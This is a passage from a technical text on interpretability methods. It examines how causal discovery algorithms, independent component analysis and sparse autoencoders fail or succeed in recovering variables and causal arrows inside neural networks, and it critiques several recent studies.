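2. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent. The sprinkler runs whatever the weather, so its line to rain goes.
3. Delete the line between two variables if they are independent given a third variable that still has a line to either of them. Among days when the grass was wet, rain gives no further information about shoes, and neither does the sprinkler, so both of those lines go. Repeat with two conditioning variables at a time, then three, until no variable has enough neighbors left.
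4. Find pairs that have no line between them but share a neighbor. If PC deleted the pair's line without conditioning on that neighbor, point both arrows into it. Rain and the sprinkler were independent before we considered the grass, so the grass must be their common effect, or collider. If it were a link between them or their common cause, they would be related.
5. Point the remaining lines in whatever direction avoids creating a collider that step 4 would have found. Here the last arrow must run from grass to shoes.

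PC recovers the true graph in this case, but several graphs can imply exactly the same independences. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all make A and C independent given B, so no independence test can separate them. Such graphs form a Markov equivalence class. As the data grow without limit, PC converges on the class that contains the true graph, and it leaves a line undirected if its direction varies within the class. Besides independent samples and correct test results, this guarantee needs three assumptions:

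- The Markov condition: once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing except its own effects gives further information about it.
- Faithfulness: every independence in the data reflects a missing causal path, not a coincidence or a cancellation.
- Causal sufficiency: no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones.

The guarantee gives no error rate for a finite sample, and *D'ya like DAGs?* (Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden, 2021) warns that conditional independence tests need large samples to be reliable. Undirected lines are a minor problem for interpretability, because a network computes its layers in a fixed order and an arrow between two layers can only point forward.

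### Scores and gradient descent

Other algorithms give each candidate graph a score that rewards a good fit to the data and penalizes extra arrows. Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no arrows, repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most until no addition helps, and then removes arrows in the same way. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2025) explains that GES also finds the true equivalence class when data is unlimited. With finite data, GES can get stuck at a graph that no single change improves. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) finds that this happens especially when the true graph is dense.

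NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the step-by-step search with gradient descent. It keeps a table of weights W, in which Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j, and adjusts all the weights at once. To prevent loops, it requires

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0,

where d is the number of variables and W∘W is the table with every weight squared. The matrix exponential adds up the products of squared weights along every route through the graph, and the trace tr keeps only the routes that return to their starting point. As a result, h is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. DAGMA, from 2022, uses a logarithm of a determinant for the same purpose.

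When a search measures fit by squared error, the direction of an arrow can depend on the variables' units. Suppose B is always twice A. An arrow from A to B with weight 2 explains B completely, so the remaining error is the squared size of A. An arrow from B to A with weight ½ leaves the squared size of B, which is four times as large. Ignoring any penalty on the weights, the search therefore chooses A → B. If we record B in units ten times as large, B becomes a fifth of A and the arrow reverses. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no natural units, so an arrow between two of them could reflect nothing more than their scales.

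### Why PC fails on the adding network

These algorithms assume some noise in each variable, but a deterministic network has noise only in its inputs. The Markov condition then holds trivially, since an activation can't vary once we fix its direct causes, but faithfulness fails.

For example, suppose we choose the inputs x, y and z of the adding network from earlier independently, and record them along with the intermediate sum S = x + y and the total T = S + z. The true graph has four arrows: x → S, y → S, S → T and z → T. PC begins with ten lines and deletes seven, one more than it should.

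| What PC finds | Lines deleted | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| x, y and z are independent of each other | x–y, x–z, y–z | yes |
| S and z are independent | S–z | yes |
| x and y are each independent of T given S | x–T, y–T | yes |
| S is independent of T given x and y | S–T | no |

The last result is true but misleading. Once we fix x and y, S is constant and therefore independent of everything. PC then returns a graph with arrows from x and y to S, but no edge between S and the output. A researcher who trusted this graph would conclude that the network computes x + y but never uses it.

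Exact copies cause more damage. If X causes A, and B is a copy of A, then X is independent of A given B and independent of B given A, so PC deletes the lines from X to both. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues) shows this in census records of 3,000 people, which listed each person's income twice, once as reported and once multiplied by a constant. PC kept the line between the two incomes but deleted every line from either income to age, sex and occupation. Copies are common in transformers, where each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so later layers can often read the same information in many places.

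### Theories of discovery without noise

Determinism is an old problem in causal discovery. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) explains that data from a deterministic system contain every independence the graph implies, plus others it doesn't. In 1990, researchers proposed a stricter graphical rule, D-separation with a capital D, to account for these extra independences. Yang and colleagues say it remained unclear whether the rule captures all of them.

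Instead of faithfulness, Li and colleagues make the weaker assumption that every graph outside the true graph's equivalence class either violates the Markov condition or has more arrows than the true graph. They show that under this assumption, an exhaustive search for the best-scoring graph finds the true graph's class. This would work on the adding network, because no other graph with four or fewer arrows satisfies the Markov condition. It would fail if the network also stored a copy of S, because a graph in which T reads the copy would have as many arrows as one in which T reads the original, and would fit equally well.

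Exhaustive search is also slow, so Li and colleagues designed a faster method. It first detects which variables are exact functions of others, then runs a modified GES on all the variables, and finally searches exhaustively around the deterministic ones. They also had to change the usual score, because it contains the logarithm of the noise variance, which falls towards minus infinity as the noise disappears. But their guarantee covers only the arrows among variables with noise and the arrows between these and the deterministic variables. In a fully recorded network, all the variables after the inputs are deterministic, so the guarantee doesn't cover the arrows among them, which are almost all that an interpretability researcher wants to know.

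Yang and colleagues do identify arrows between deterministic variables in linear models. Among other conditions, each effect must depend on at least one independent source that its direct cause doesn't depend on. The adding network meets this condition, because S depends on y while x doesn't, and T depends on z while S doesn't. A language model isn't linear, and it generally won't meet this condition either. By the end of the first attention layer, the activations at the last word can already depend on every earlier word, and later layers add no new sources.

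### Leaving variables out

Researchers could bring the noise back by recording fewer variables. If they leave y out of the adding network's records, S varies for a reason outside the records, and PC finds all three of the remaining connections. However, leaving out a variable that affects two others violates causal sufficiency. For example, if S is unrecorded and two later components depend on it, those components vary together, and PC may draw an arrow between them even though neither affects the other.

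*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls such violations inevitable in practice, because nobody can observe every real-world variable. Researchers can record every variable in a neural network, but doing so makes every relation deterministic. They therefore have to give up either causal sufficiency or faithfulness, and it is hard to know how much of one to trade for the other. Fast causal inference (FCI), a generalization of PC, tolerates hidden common causes, but it still relies on independence tests, which can give wrong results when relations are deterministic.

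Grouping activations may help a little. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that faithfulness can fail among the parts of a group and still hold between groups. If all the copies of S are in one group, they can no longer hide each other's connections. But forming that group requires already knowing which activations carry S, which is the alignment map researchers were trying to find.

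### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness can also fail because two causal paths cancel. Suppose that A raises C directly by 1, and also raises B by 2, while each unit of B lowers C by 0.5. The total effect of A on C is

1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0.

A and C are then unrelated in the data, so PC deletes a real arrow. Cancellations can be less obvious. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example with four variables in which two directly connected variables are independent given the other two when the coefficients satisfy a single equation.

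The usual defense of faithfulness is that exact cancellations have probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random. This argument is weak for a trained network, because training adjusts all the weights together and may well favor components that offset each other. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found something similar in language models. When researchers ablated one attention layer (removed its contribution), another layer compensated. Later layers also suppressed the answer that earlier layers had favored. Even inexact compensation can cause problems, because a statistical test will miss a small enough remaining effect.

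Ablation doesn't solve the problem by itself. Removing A in the example leaves C unchanged, so a researcher who looked only at C would also miss the arrow. The solution is to change A while holding B at its original value, which makes C change by the full direct effect. Path patching does this for one connection at a time. As defined in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the effect of the connection from component i to component j is

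sᵢⱼ(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with only the signal from i to j replaced)),

where f is the network, x is the input and M is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the correct answer. Everything else that reads from i still receives the original signal.

### What intervening adds

Path patching is possible because researchers already know how the network's components connect and can rerun the network with any activation changed. They therefore rarely have a good reason to infer its arrows from passive data, and doing so can be seriously misleading.

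*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. If two activations always rise and fall together on natural prompts, passive data can't show what would happen if only one of them changed. Let F(h) be the model's output as a function of its activations h, and let v be a direction in which the activations never vary. Adding any multiple of v·(h − h₀) to F, where h₀ is one of the observed settings, leaves every recorded output the same but can change the effect of an edit along v by any amount. Correlations, class comparisons and probes therefore can't determine even the sign of that effect.

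Guo and colleagues compared passive and gradient-based predictions on four pairs of language models and SAEs. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, and computing it requires access to the network's functions. When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases where the ablation had any effect. Linear probes fitted to passive data predicted it correctly in 17–35% of cases. The probes probably scored below half in part because a probe that reads only the last word predicts no change for features active only on earlier words.

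In Guo and colleagues' example, Google's Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a passive method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example after the fact, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. In their main experiments, nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the directions in which they had seen activations vary. This is partly because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, and more prompts would have covered more directions.

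### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (March 2026), Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz applied causal discovery directly to a language model's features. They wanted to find out which concepts interact as a model reasons, without anyone naming the concepts first. They studied GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets: ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA.

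For each dataset, they averaged the layer-12 activations over all the words of each prompt and trained an SAE with 256 features, of which exactly 13 are active on any prompt. They then took the 64 most frequently active features and looked for a table of weights W that predicts each feature from the others. If C is the table of feature activations, with one row for each prompt, they minimized

‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W).

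The first term is the prediction error, the second favors few arrows, and the third discourages loops. Meherab and colleagues attribute h to DAGMA, but their formula is the one from NOTEARS. The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows, about 6% of the possible number.

To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues introduced the Causal Fidelity Score. It measures how much more downstream features change when a feature with many outgoing arrows is set to zero than when a random feature is, using 20 features of each kind. A score of 1 means no difference from chance. Features chosen using the graph averaged 5.65 over 15 runs. The features with the highest variance scored 3.38, the most active SAE features scored 2.48, and randomly chosen features scored 1.03. Meherab and colleagues conclude that the graph captures causal information that the SAE alone does not provide.

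However, nobody set these features to zero in GPT-2. The score measures the change in CW, which is the fitted linear model's own prediction. Setting feature i to zero changes the prediction for feature j by Wᵢⱼ times the activation of i, so the effect they report for feature i simplifies to

Δᵢ = (average of |Wᵢⱼ| over i's outgoing arrows) × (sum of i's activations over the prompts).

One can calculate this score without running GPT-2 again. It shows which features have large weights in the fitted table, which also determined which features to test. The score would be just as high even if the arrows had nothing to do with how GPT-2 works.

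The comparison with random features is also a problem because a random feature often has no outgoing arrows, which makes its effect zero. Meherab and colleagues replace any effect below 0.001 with 0.001 and cap each ratio at 10, and they say that many ratios reach the cap. Because of the cap, they call the score a lower bound, but it is a lower bound only on the uncapped ratio. They suggest comparing against random features that have at least one outgoing arrow, which would probably lower the score.

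The choice of variables is a more basic problem. All 64 features come from layer 12, and GPT-2 computes that layer from the one before it, so no feature in layer 12 can cause another. If two of them vary together, the cause is in the prompt, in an earlier layer, or in the SAE, which keeps exactly 13 features active and so lets one feature displace another. The correct causal graph for these 64 variables therefore has no arrows. The method found correlations with hidden common causes, and the direction of each arrow may depend on the features' scales, as in the example with A and B.

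Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that their model is linear, that they used one layer of one network, and that their comparison methods are simplified. They also advise treating the graphs as partial evidence, not a complete explanation. But they don't list the simulated interventions as a limitation, and a reader who saw only the headline result could easily assume it came from an experiment on GPT-2.

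### An earlier version with real interventions

Eight years earlier, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) avoided both problems in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They trained autoencoders at three or four layers of each image-classification network to compress its activations into a smaller set of concepts. While the network processed an image, they set each concept to zero with a probability of 0.1, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the later concepts and the output. They then fitted a probabilistic causal model to these records.

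In a network that detects pedestrians, the concepts could be ranked by their average causal effect on the classification. One that seemed to represent a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, while one that seemed to represent feet had an effect of only 0.0007. The network could evidently recognize feet without relying on them much, which passive data alone could not have established.

Harradon and colleagues used real interventions, but they assumed that every concept in one layer affects every concept in the next and estimated only the strengths of those effects. They left the search for a sparser graph to future work. Meherab and colleagues did learn the graph's structure, but without real interventions. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) inferred graphs for image networks by manipulating the weights between layers.

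### Testing learned arrows in the network

Some newer studies check individual arrows by intervening. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses a gradient-like approximation to estimate how strongly a feature in one turn of a conversation affects features in later layers. It then tests the 40 strongest arrows in each graph by changing the first feature in the language model itself and measuring the second. The test covers 300 conversations and three kinds of SAE, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The direction of the effect matches the estimate almost every time, and in at least 95% of cases in every graph.

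This is much better evidence than a score computed inside the fitted model. However, it covers only the strongest arrows, so it can show that those are real but not that the graph is complete. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) learns a graph together with the SAE and intervenes on the features, but doesn't test the arrows between them. It reports that ablating a feature from this SAE changes the output 21% more than ablating one from an ordinary SAE.

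One can also skip the estimates and ablate the features one at a time. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) did this for 120 features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, and counted 52,116 sizeable effects on features in later layers. A follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), ablated all 4,065 sufficiently active features in one layer and measured the effects in three later layers. It found 1,393,850 arrows, or about 343 per feature.

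These arrows describe total effects. If a feature in layer 5 affects one in layer 17, the influence may pass through many features in between. To isolate the direct arrows, researchers would need further interventions that hold the intermediate features fixed. With enough computing power, they can measure more than a million causal relations in a single network, but the result looks little like a high-level model, and a person could not read it as an algorithm.

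### Arrows depend on the choice of variables

A causal model can have a short list of arrows only if it has a short list of suitable variables. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the circuits researchers discover depend on how they define the graph, which variables they intervene on, and how they measure success. Researchers would still have to make all of these choices even with better algorithms for finding arrows.

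*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) learns the arrows by masking parts of a given input. For a sentence of n words, for example, it runs the network on all 2ⁿ versions that can be made by masking words. It then gives each combination of words a weight, equal to the part of the output that appears only when all of them are present. In "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" together contribute a meaning that none has separately. The paper proves that the network's output on any masked version is exactly the sum of the weights of the combinations whose words are all unmasked. Between 10 and 100 combinations are usually enough for a close approximation.

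But the variables are combinations of inputs, not intermediate values that the network computes. For the adding network, with zero as the masked value, the method produces three arrows, one from each number to the total. The graph is exact, but it is the same whether the network adds x and y first or y and z first.

Arrows might still help researchers interpret variables they already have. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) uses a discovered causal graph to name unlabeled measurements. In recordings from a car, the system found that an unlabeled signal lay on a causal path from vertical acceleration to pitch rate, and correctly named it longitudinal acceleration. With half the names hidden, it did 2.2 times as well on car signals as the best method that ignored causal structure. SAE features also lack reliable names, so the idea could be useful for them. But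 Zhang and colleagues tested it on vehicles, robots and questionnaires, where most variables already corresponded to something people measure.

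## Recovering hidden variables with independent component analysis and sparse coding

Causal discovery algorithms find causal links only among the variables they are given. In a neural network, the useful variables are usually hidden (not measured directly), and each may be spread over many activations. To recover them, researchers assume that the variables have some statistical property, then look for coordinates in which the data have it. For independent component analysis (ICA), they assume that the variables are independent, and for sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs), that only a few are active at a time.

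### Unmixing independent sources

Suppose several microphones each record a different blend of the same voices. ICA tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone. Its model is

x = As,

where x is a list of measurements, s is a list of hidden sources, and A is a table showing how much of each source enters each measurement. For a network, x would be the activations at one layer. In the basic version that Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) review in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, there are as many sources as measurements, A is invertible, and there is no noise. The sources must also be independent and non-Gaussian, meaning that they don't follow a bell curve.

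Independence alone isn't enough to recover the sources. Suppose we rotate two independent standard Gaussian sources, s₁ and s₂, by 45 degrees to get (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and (s₁ + s₂)/√2. The probability density of the original pair is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change this distance, so the new pair is also two independent standard Gaussians, and we can't tell from any amount of data which pair is the original.

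If s₁ and s₂ are instead coin flips worth +1 or −1, an algorithm can detect the same rotation because the new coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent. Whenever the first new coordinate is nonzero, the two coins must have matched, so the second is zero. More generally, a mixture of independent sources tends to look more Gaussian than the sources. ICA programs therefore rescale the data until the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which leaves only a rotation unknown, and then choose the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. This recovers the sources except for their order, sign and scale. The scale stays unknown because doubling a source and halving its column in A gives the same measurements.

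In the adding network, for example, if the three input numbers are independent and a layer stores all three in a linear mixture, ICA recovers each of them. If the layer also stores the sum of the first two, ICA still returns only the three inputs, because the sum depends on them. But if a later layer keeps only that sum and the third number, which are independent of each other, ICA recovers both. ICA can therefore find an intermediate variable, but only in a layer that no longer stores the numbers it was computed from.

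### ICA on language-model activations

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, early studies found ICA on network activations no more interpretable than SAEs. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that this was partly due to the software. A few activation vectors in a language model are much longer than the rest, and a few components never stabilize, so standard programs often reject a whole layer. Liu and Han scaled every vector to the same length and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had stabilized. With a million activations per layer, this raised the number of usable layers in GPT-2 Small from 2 to 10, out of 12.

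They then drew 50 random components from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Experts could label 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident about 127. A second expert tested these 127 labels with new prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. For example, a GPT-2 component labeled "after" scored −22.4 on that word in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but only −1.0 when they replaced it with "when". Another component responded to "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash" in the same sentence, so it seems to track a financial context rather than a single word.

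Many ICA components resembled a feature in a public SAE, but others had no close match. In a benchmark that removes the features most associated with a topic, ICA did better than SAEs when a small or medium number of features were removed, but SAEs caught up when more were removed.

These results support using ICA to get candidate variables with little compute, but they don't confirm its assumptions. The algorithm returns the most non-Gaussian directions it can find whether or not the model's concepts are independent, and a direction can be easy to label without being one of the original sources. ICA also can't return more components than the layer has dimensions (768 in GPT-2 Small), so if a layer represents tens of thousands of concepts, most of them can't have their own component.

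### Why nonlinear mixing defeats uniqueness

The guarantee for ICA also requires linear mixing. Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that the sources are not identifiable if the mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function and the data are independent samples with no further structure.

Their construction produces independent "sources" from almost any data. With two measurements, x₁ and x₂, it works like this:

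1. Replace each x₁ with its rank, expressed as the share of cases that have a smaller x₁. Call this z₁.
2. Among cases with the same x₁, replace each x₂ with its rank in the same way. Call this z₂.

Within every group of cases with the same x₁, z₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so z₁ and z₂ are independent. A nonlinear mixing function can also recover x₁ and x₂ exactly from z₁ and z₂, so the pair fits the data perfectly as hidden sources. But if x₁ was s₁ + s₂, then z₁ is only the rank of that sum and corresponds to neither s₁ nor s₂. Starting with x₂ would give a different pair that fits just as well.

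In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for disentanglement, the machine-learning term for giving each underlying factor its own coordinate. Their proof uses the Gaussian rotation. They stretch each source until it follows a bell curve, rotate the sources by any angle, and undo the stretching. The new sources are independent and have exactly the same distribution as the originals, but each one depends on all of the originals. Even knowing exactly how the sources are distributed would not reveal which set is real.

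A sufficiently free change of coordinates can therefore produce independent variables, just as a sufficiently free alignment map can make any algorithm fit.

### Restoring uniqueness with side information

Researchers can recover nonlinearly mixed sources if they also observe an auxiliary variable, u, that changes how the sources behave, such as the time or place of a measurement. In the example of the rotated Gaussians, suppose both sources have variance 1 in one context, but s₂ has variance 4 in another. In the second context, the rotated coordinates have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent and researchers can rule out the rotation.

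Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka introduced in 2016, applies this idea to time series. It cuts the series into segments and trains a network to predict which segment a single measurement came from. The network can do this only by using differences in the sources' distributions between segments. With unlimited data and enough variation between segments, the network's last hidden layer becomes a linear mixture of fixed functions of the individual sources, such as their squares. Linear ICA can then separate these functions.

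In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues gave a more general guarantee with the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE). A variational autoencoder is a network that learns hidden variables from which it can regenerate the data. The iVAE also receives u, and it requires the sources to be independent once u is known:

p(s | u) = p₁(s₁ | u) × p₂(s₂ | u) × … × pₙ(sₙ | u).

The mixing function must be one-to-one and must stay the same for every value of u. Each source's distribution must belong to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, with k parameters that u can change. Write λ(u) for the list of all nk parameters. The variability condition is that u must take at least nk + 1 values, u₀ to uₙₖ, for which the differences

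λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), λ(u₂) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀)

are linearly independent. Roughly speaking, the contexts must change the sources in enough different ways that no combination of changes is redundant.

If k is at least 2 and some smoothness conditions hold, unlimited data determine the sources up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. The iVAE might then return the cube of a source, but not a blend of two sources. The guarantee is weaker when u changes only one parameter of each source. For example, if two Gaussian sources always have variance 1 and only their means change, rotating them also gives independent Gaussians in every context, so the iVAE could still return blends.

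### What could serve as side information in a language model

For a language model, u would have to be something researchers know about each activation. There are several candidates, and each has a difficulty.

| Candidate for u | Why it might help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | It takes hundreds of values and needs no labels | Many concepts are probably about as common at word 300 as at word 600 |
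| Document type | Topics differ a lot between recipes and court rulings | Related topics still occur together within each type |
| Task in the prompt | Researchers can choose it freely | They would need a great many tasks |
| Layer | Every text passes through all of them | The mixing function changes as well as the sources |
| Training checkpoint | Some developers release many of them | Training changes the mixing function too |

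Layers and checkpoints seem the least suitable, because the proof requires a fixed mixing function. Document type and task come closest to meeting the conditions, but they would have to provide many contexts. If a layer has 768 sources and u changes the mean and variance of each, the iVAE needs at least 2 × 768 + 1 = 1,537 sufficiently different contexts.

Independence given u is an even bigger obstacle. A passage about jazz is also about music, whatever type of document it appears in. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found 114,762 parent–child pairs of this kind among the 131,072 features of one SAE. An algorithm's variables also depend on each other by design. For example, a sum depends on its two terms unless u holds those terms fixed.

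### When a sparse dictionary is unique

SAEs need neither independence nor side information, and they can find more features than a layer has dimensions. However, one activation vector can usually be written as a sum of dictionary directions in many ways. For example, if a dictionary contains the map directions east, north and northeast, a point one step east and one step north can be described either as those two steps or as one longer step northeast. Limiting each point to one direction leaves only the second description, but a limit of two allows both.

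With a known dictionary D and at most k active features per input, the codes are unique if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. The reason is short. If two codes z and z′ gave the same vector, then D(z − z′) would be zero, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. A stronger condition also keeps small errors small:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for all sufficiently sparse z. This is the restricted isometry property, which roughly requires any small set of directions to be close to perpendicular.

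When D is also unknown, the data must contain enough different combinations of features. Peng and colleagues prove that if activations are exact sparse sums, and every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, then no other dictionary of the same size can describe the activations equally sparsely. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many features for some inputs. But requiring every combination is a very strong condition. With 16,384 features and 64 active at once, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, and many could never occur in real text.

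Their more practical theorem, the recovery principle, covers SAEs that are too small to hold every feature. It guarantees that an SAE with m features approximately recovers any feature i whose frequency pᵢ satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C × (total frequency of all features outside the m most common),

where C is a constant. It assumes a low reconstruction error, the right sparsity level, and that each feature sometimes appears without any given other one. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of m. For 16,384 features, that is 128 times an unknown constant. Simulated SAEs recovered many more than the bound requires, but it still covers only the most common features. An auditor may care most about a feature that is active on one prompt in a million, and this theorem is unlikely to cover it.

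Parent and child features need separate treatment because a child never appears without its parent. If "jazz" is active only when "music" is, one can subtract part of the "music" direction from the "jazz" direction and increase the activation of "music" to keep the total the same. The directions therefore aren't unique, but each feature is still active on the same texts as before. For this reason, Peng and colleagues guarantee only that an SAE can identify which texts activate such features, not that it can recover their exact directions.

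### Whether trained SAEs meet the conditions

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) measure how closely trained SAEs follow the theory. They first prove that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same directions but produce SAEs that detect different concepts in the same sentence.

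More encouragingly, they prove that two accurate SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if the isometry condition holds for the combinations of features that actually occur and those combinations are varied enough. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

To test this, Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. The standard design, TopK, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. They added three changes one at a time. Overlap is the number of features active in both SAEs on an input, divided by the number active in either.

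| SAE design | Overlap, synthetic data | Error, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.447 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Also allows negative activations | 0.49 | 0.318 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Also penalizes overlapping directions | 0.49 | 0.318 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Also uses a more powerful encoder | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data generated from a real sparse dictionary, the full design is almost perfectly reproducible. On Pythia-160M, it has the lowest error of the four but also the lowest overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Pythia's activations also may not be sums of a few features from a dictionary of this size, in which case better training wouldn't help. Either way, the error is far from zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee close agreement.

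### How many features survive a new random seed

Several studies have measured how often SAEs trained with different random seeds learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but only to around 8%, where it leveled off after 10 billion tokens.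 An older SAE design had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Removing unstable features also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency. Unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation, while stable features more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings.

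Some of the disagreement between runs may arise because SAEs learn different directions within similar subspaces. Individual unstable features rarely recur, but together they span similar subspaces in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 nearly every time, but a direction learned within the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. An auditor might be able to rely on such a subspace even if no single direction in it is meaningful.

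Peng and colleagues found that features were more stable across SAE sizes. They studied two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in each of the five larger ones. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26–59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance. More common features were more likely to persist, as their theory predicts. Very large SAEs contain many rare features, which could partly explain the 30% figure for Llama, though the studies also used different models and kinds of activations.

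### Convincing labels for untrained networks

Reproducibility matters partly because readable labels are weak evidence. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, based on texts that activated the feature. It then judged whether the words highlighted in new texts matched the explanation.

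The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially for the larger models. They fell close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a language model can correctly describe the text that activates it, even though the network hasn't learned anything.

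Heap and colleagues did find that features in the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, as one would expect if they became more abstract, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few words. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features mostly disappeared when they trained their SAEs on a random GPT-2, although the automatic labels could still score well. A list of discovered variables is therefore much more convincing if it includes both a seed comparison and an untrained control.

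### Testing SAEs on four known concepts

None of these tests shows whether a feature corresponds to the right concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, checked this by generating sentences with four known properties: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment, and domain (such as science or fantasy). They trained several kinds of SAE on 382,459 sentences and compared them with probes trained on labels for these properties.

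Probes matched the concepts much better than single SAE features did, at least until two concepts became almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about 10 of them. An automatic procedure that treated every feature as a variable would therefore split a concept such as "sentiment" into many variables.

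Mueller and colleagues then changed the feature most correlated with each concept and measured the effects on all four. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. In Gemma-2-2B, with only weak correlations in the training data, the average score was 0.45 for TopK SAEs and 0.25 for an older design. In both cases, the combined side effects were more than twice as large as the intended effect. The edits were strong, at five times the feature's highest normal activation, so gentler ones might cause fewer side effects.

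Each feature affected several concepts by itself. The side effects didn't come from interactions between features, because changing two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. This could mean that the SAE had found the wrong direction, or that a different feature controls the concept in the output. A less worrying possibility is that the network uses one concept to compute another, in which case changing even a perfectly identified feature should affect both. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which causal arrows connect the concepts.

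### From independent sources to arrows

ICA can't find causal arrows between the sources it recovers, because it assumes the sources are independent. If one source affected another, the two would generally be dependent, so the correct causal graph for independent sources has no arrows between them. ICA therefore yields variables but not an algorithm that relates them, and the same is true of SAEs.

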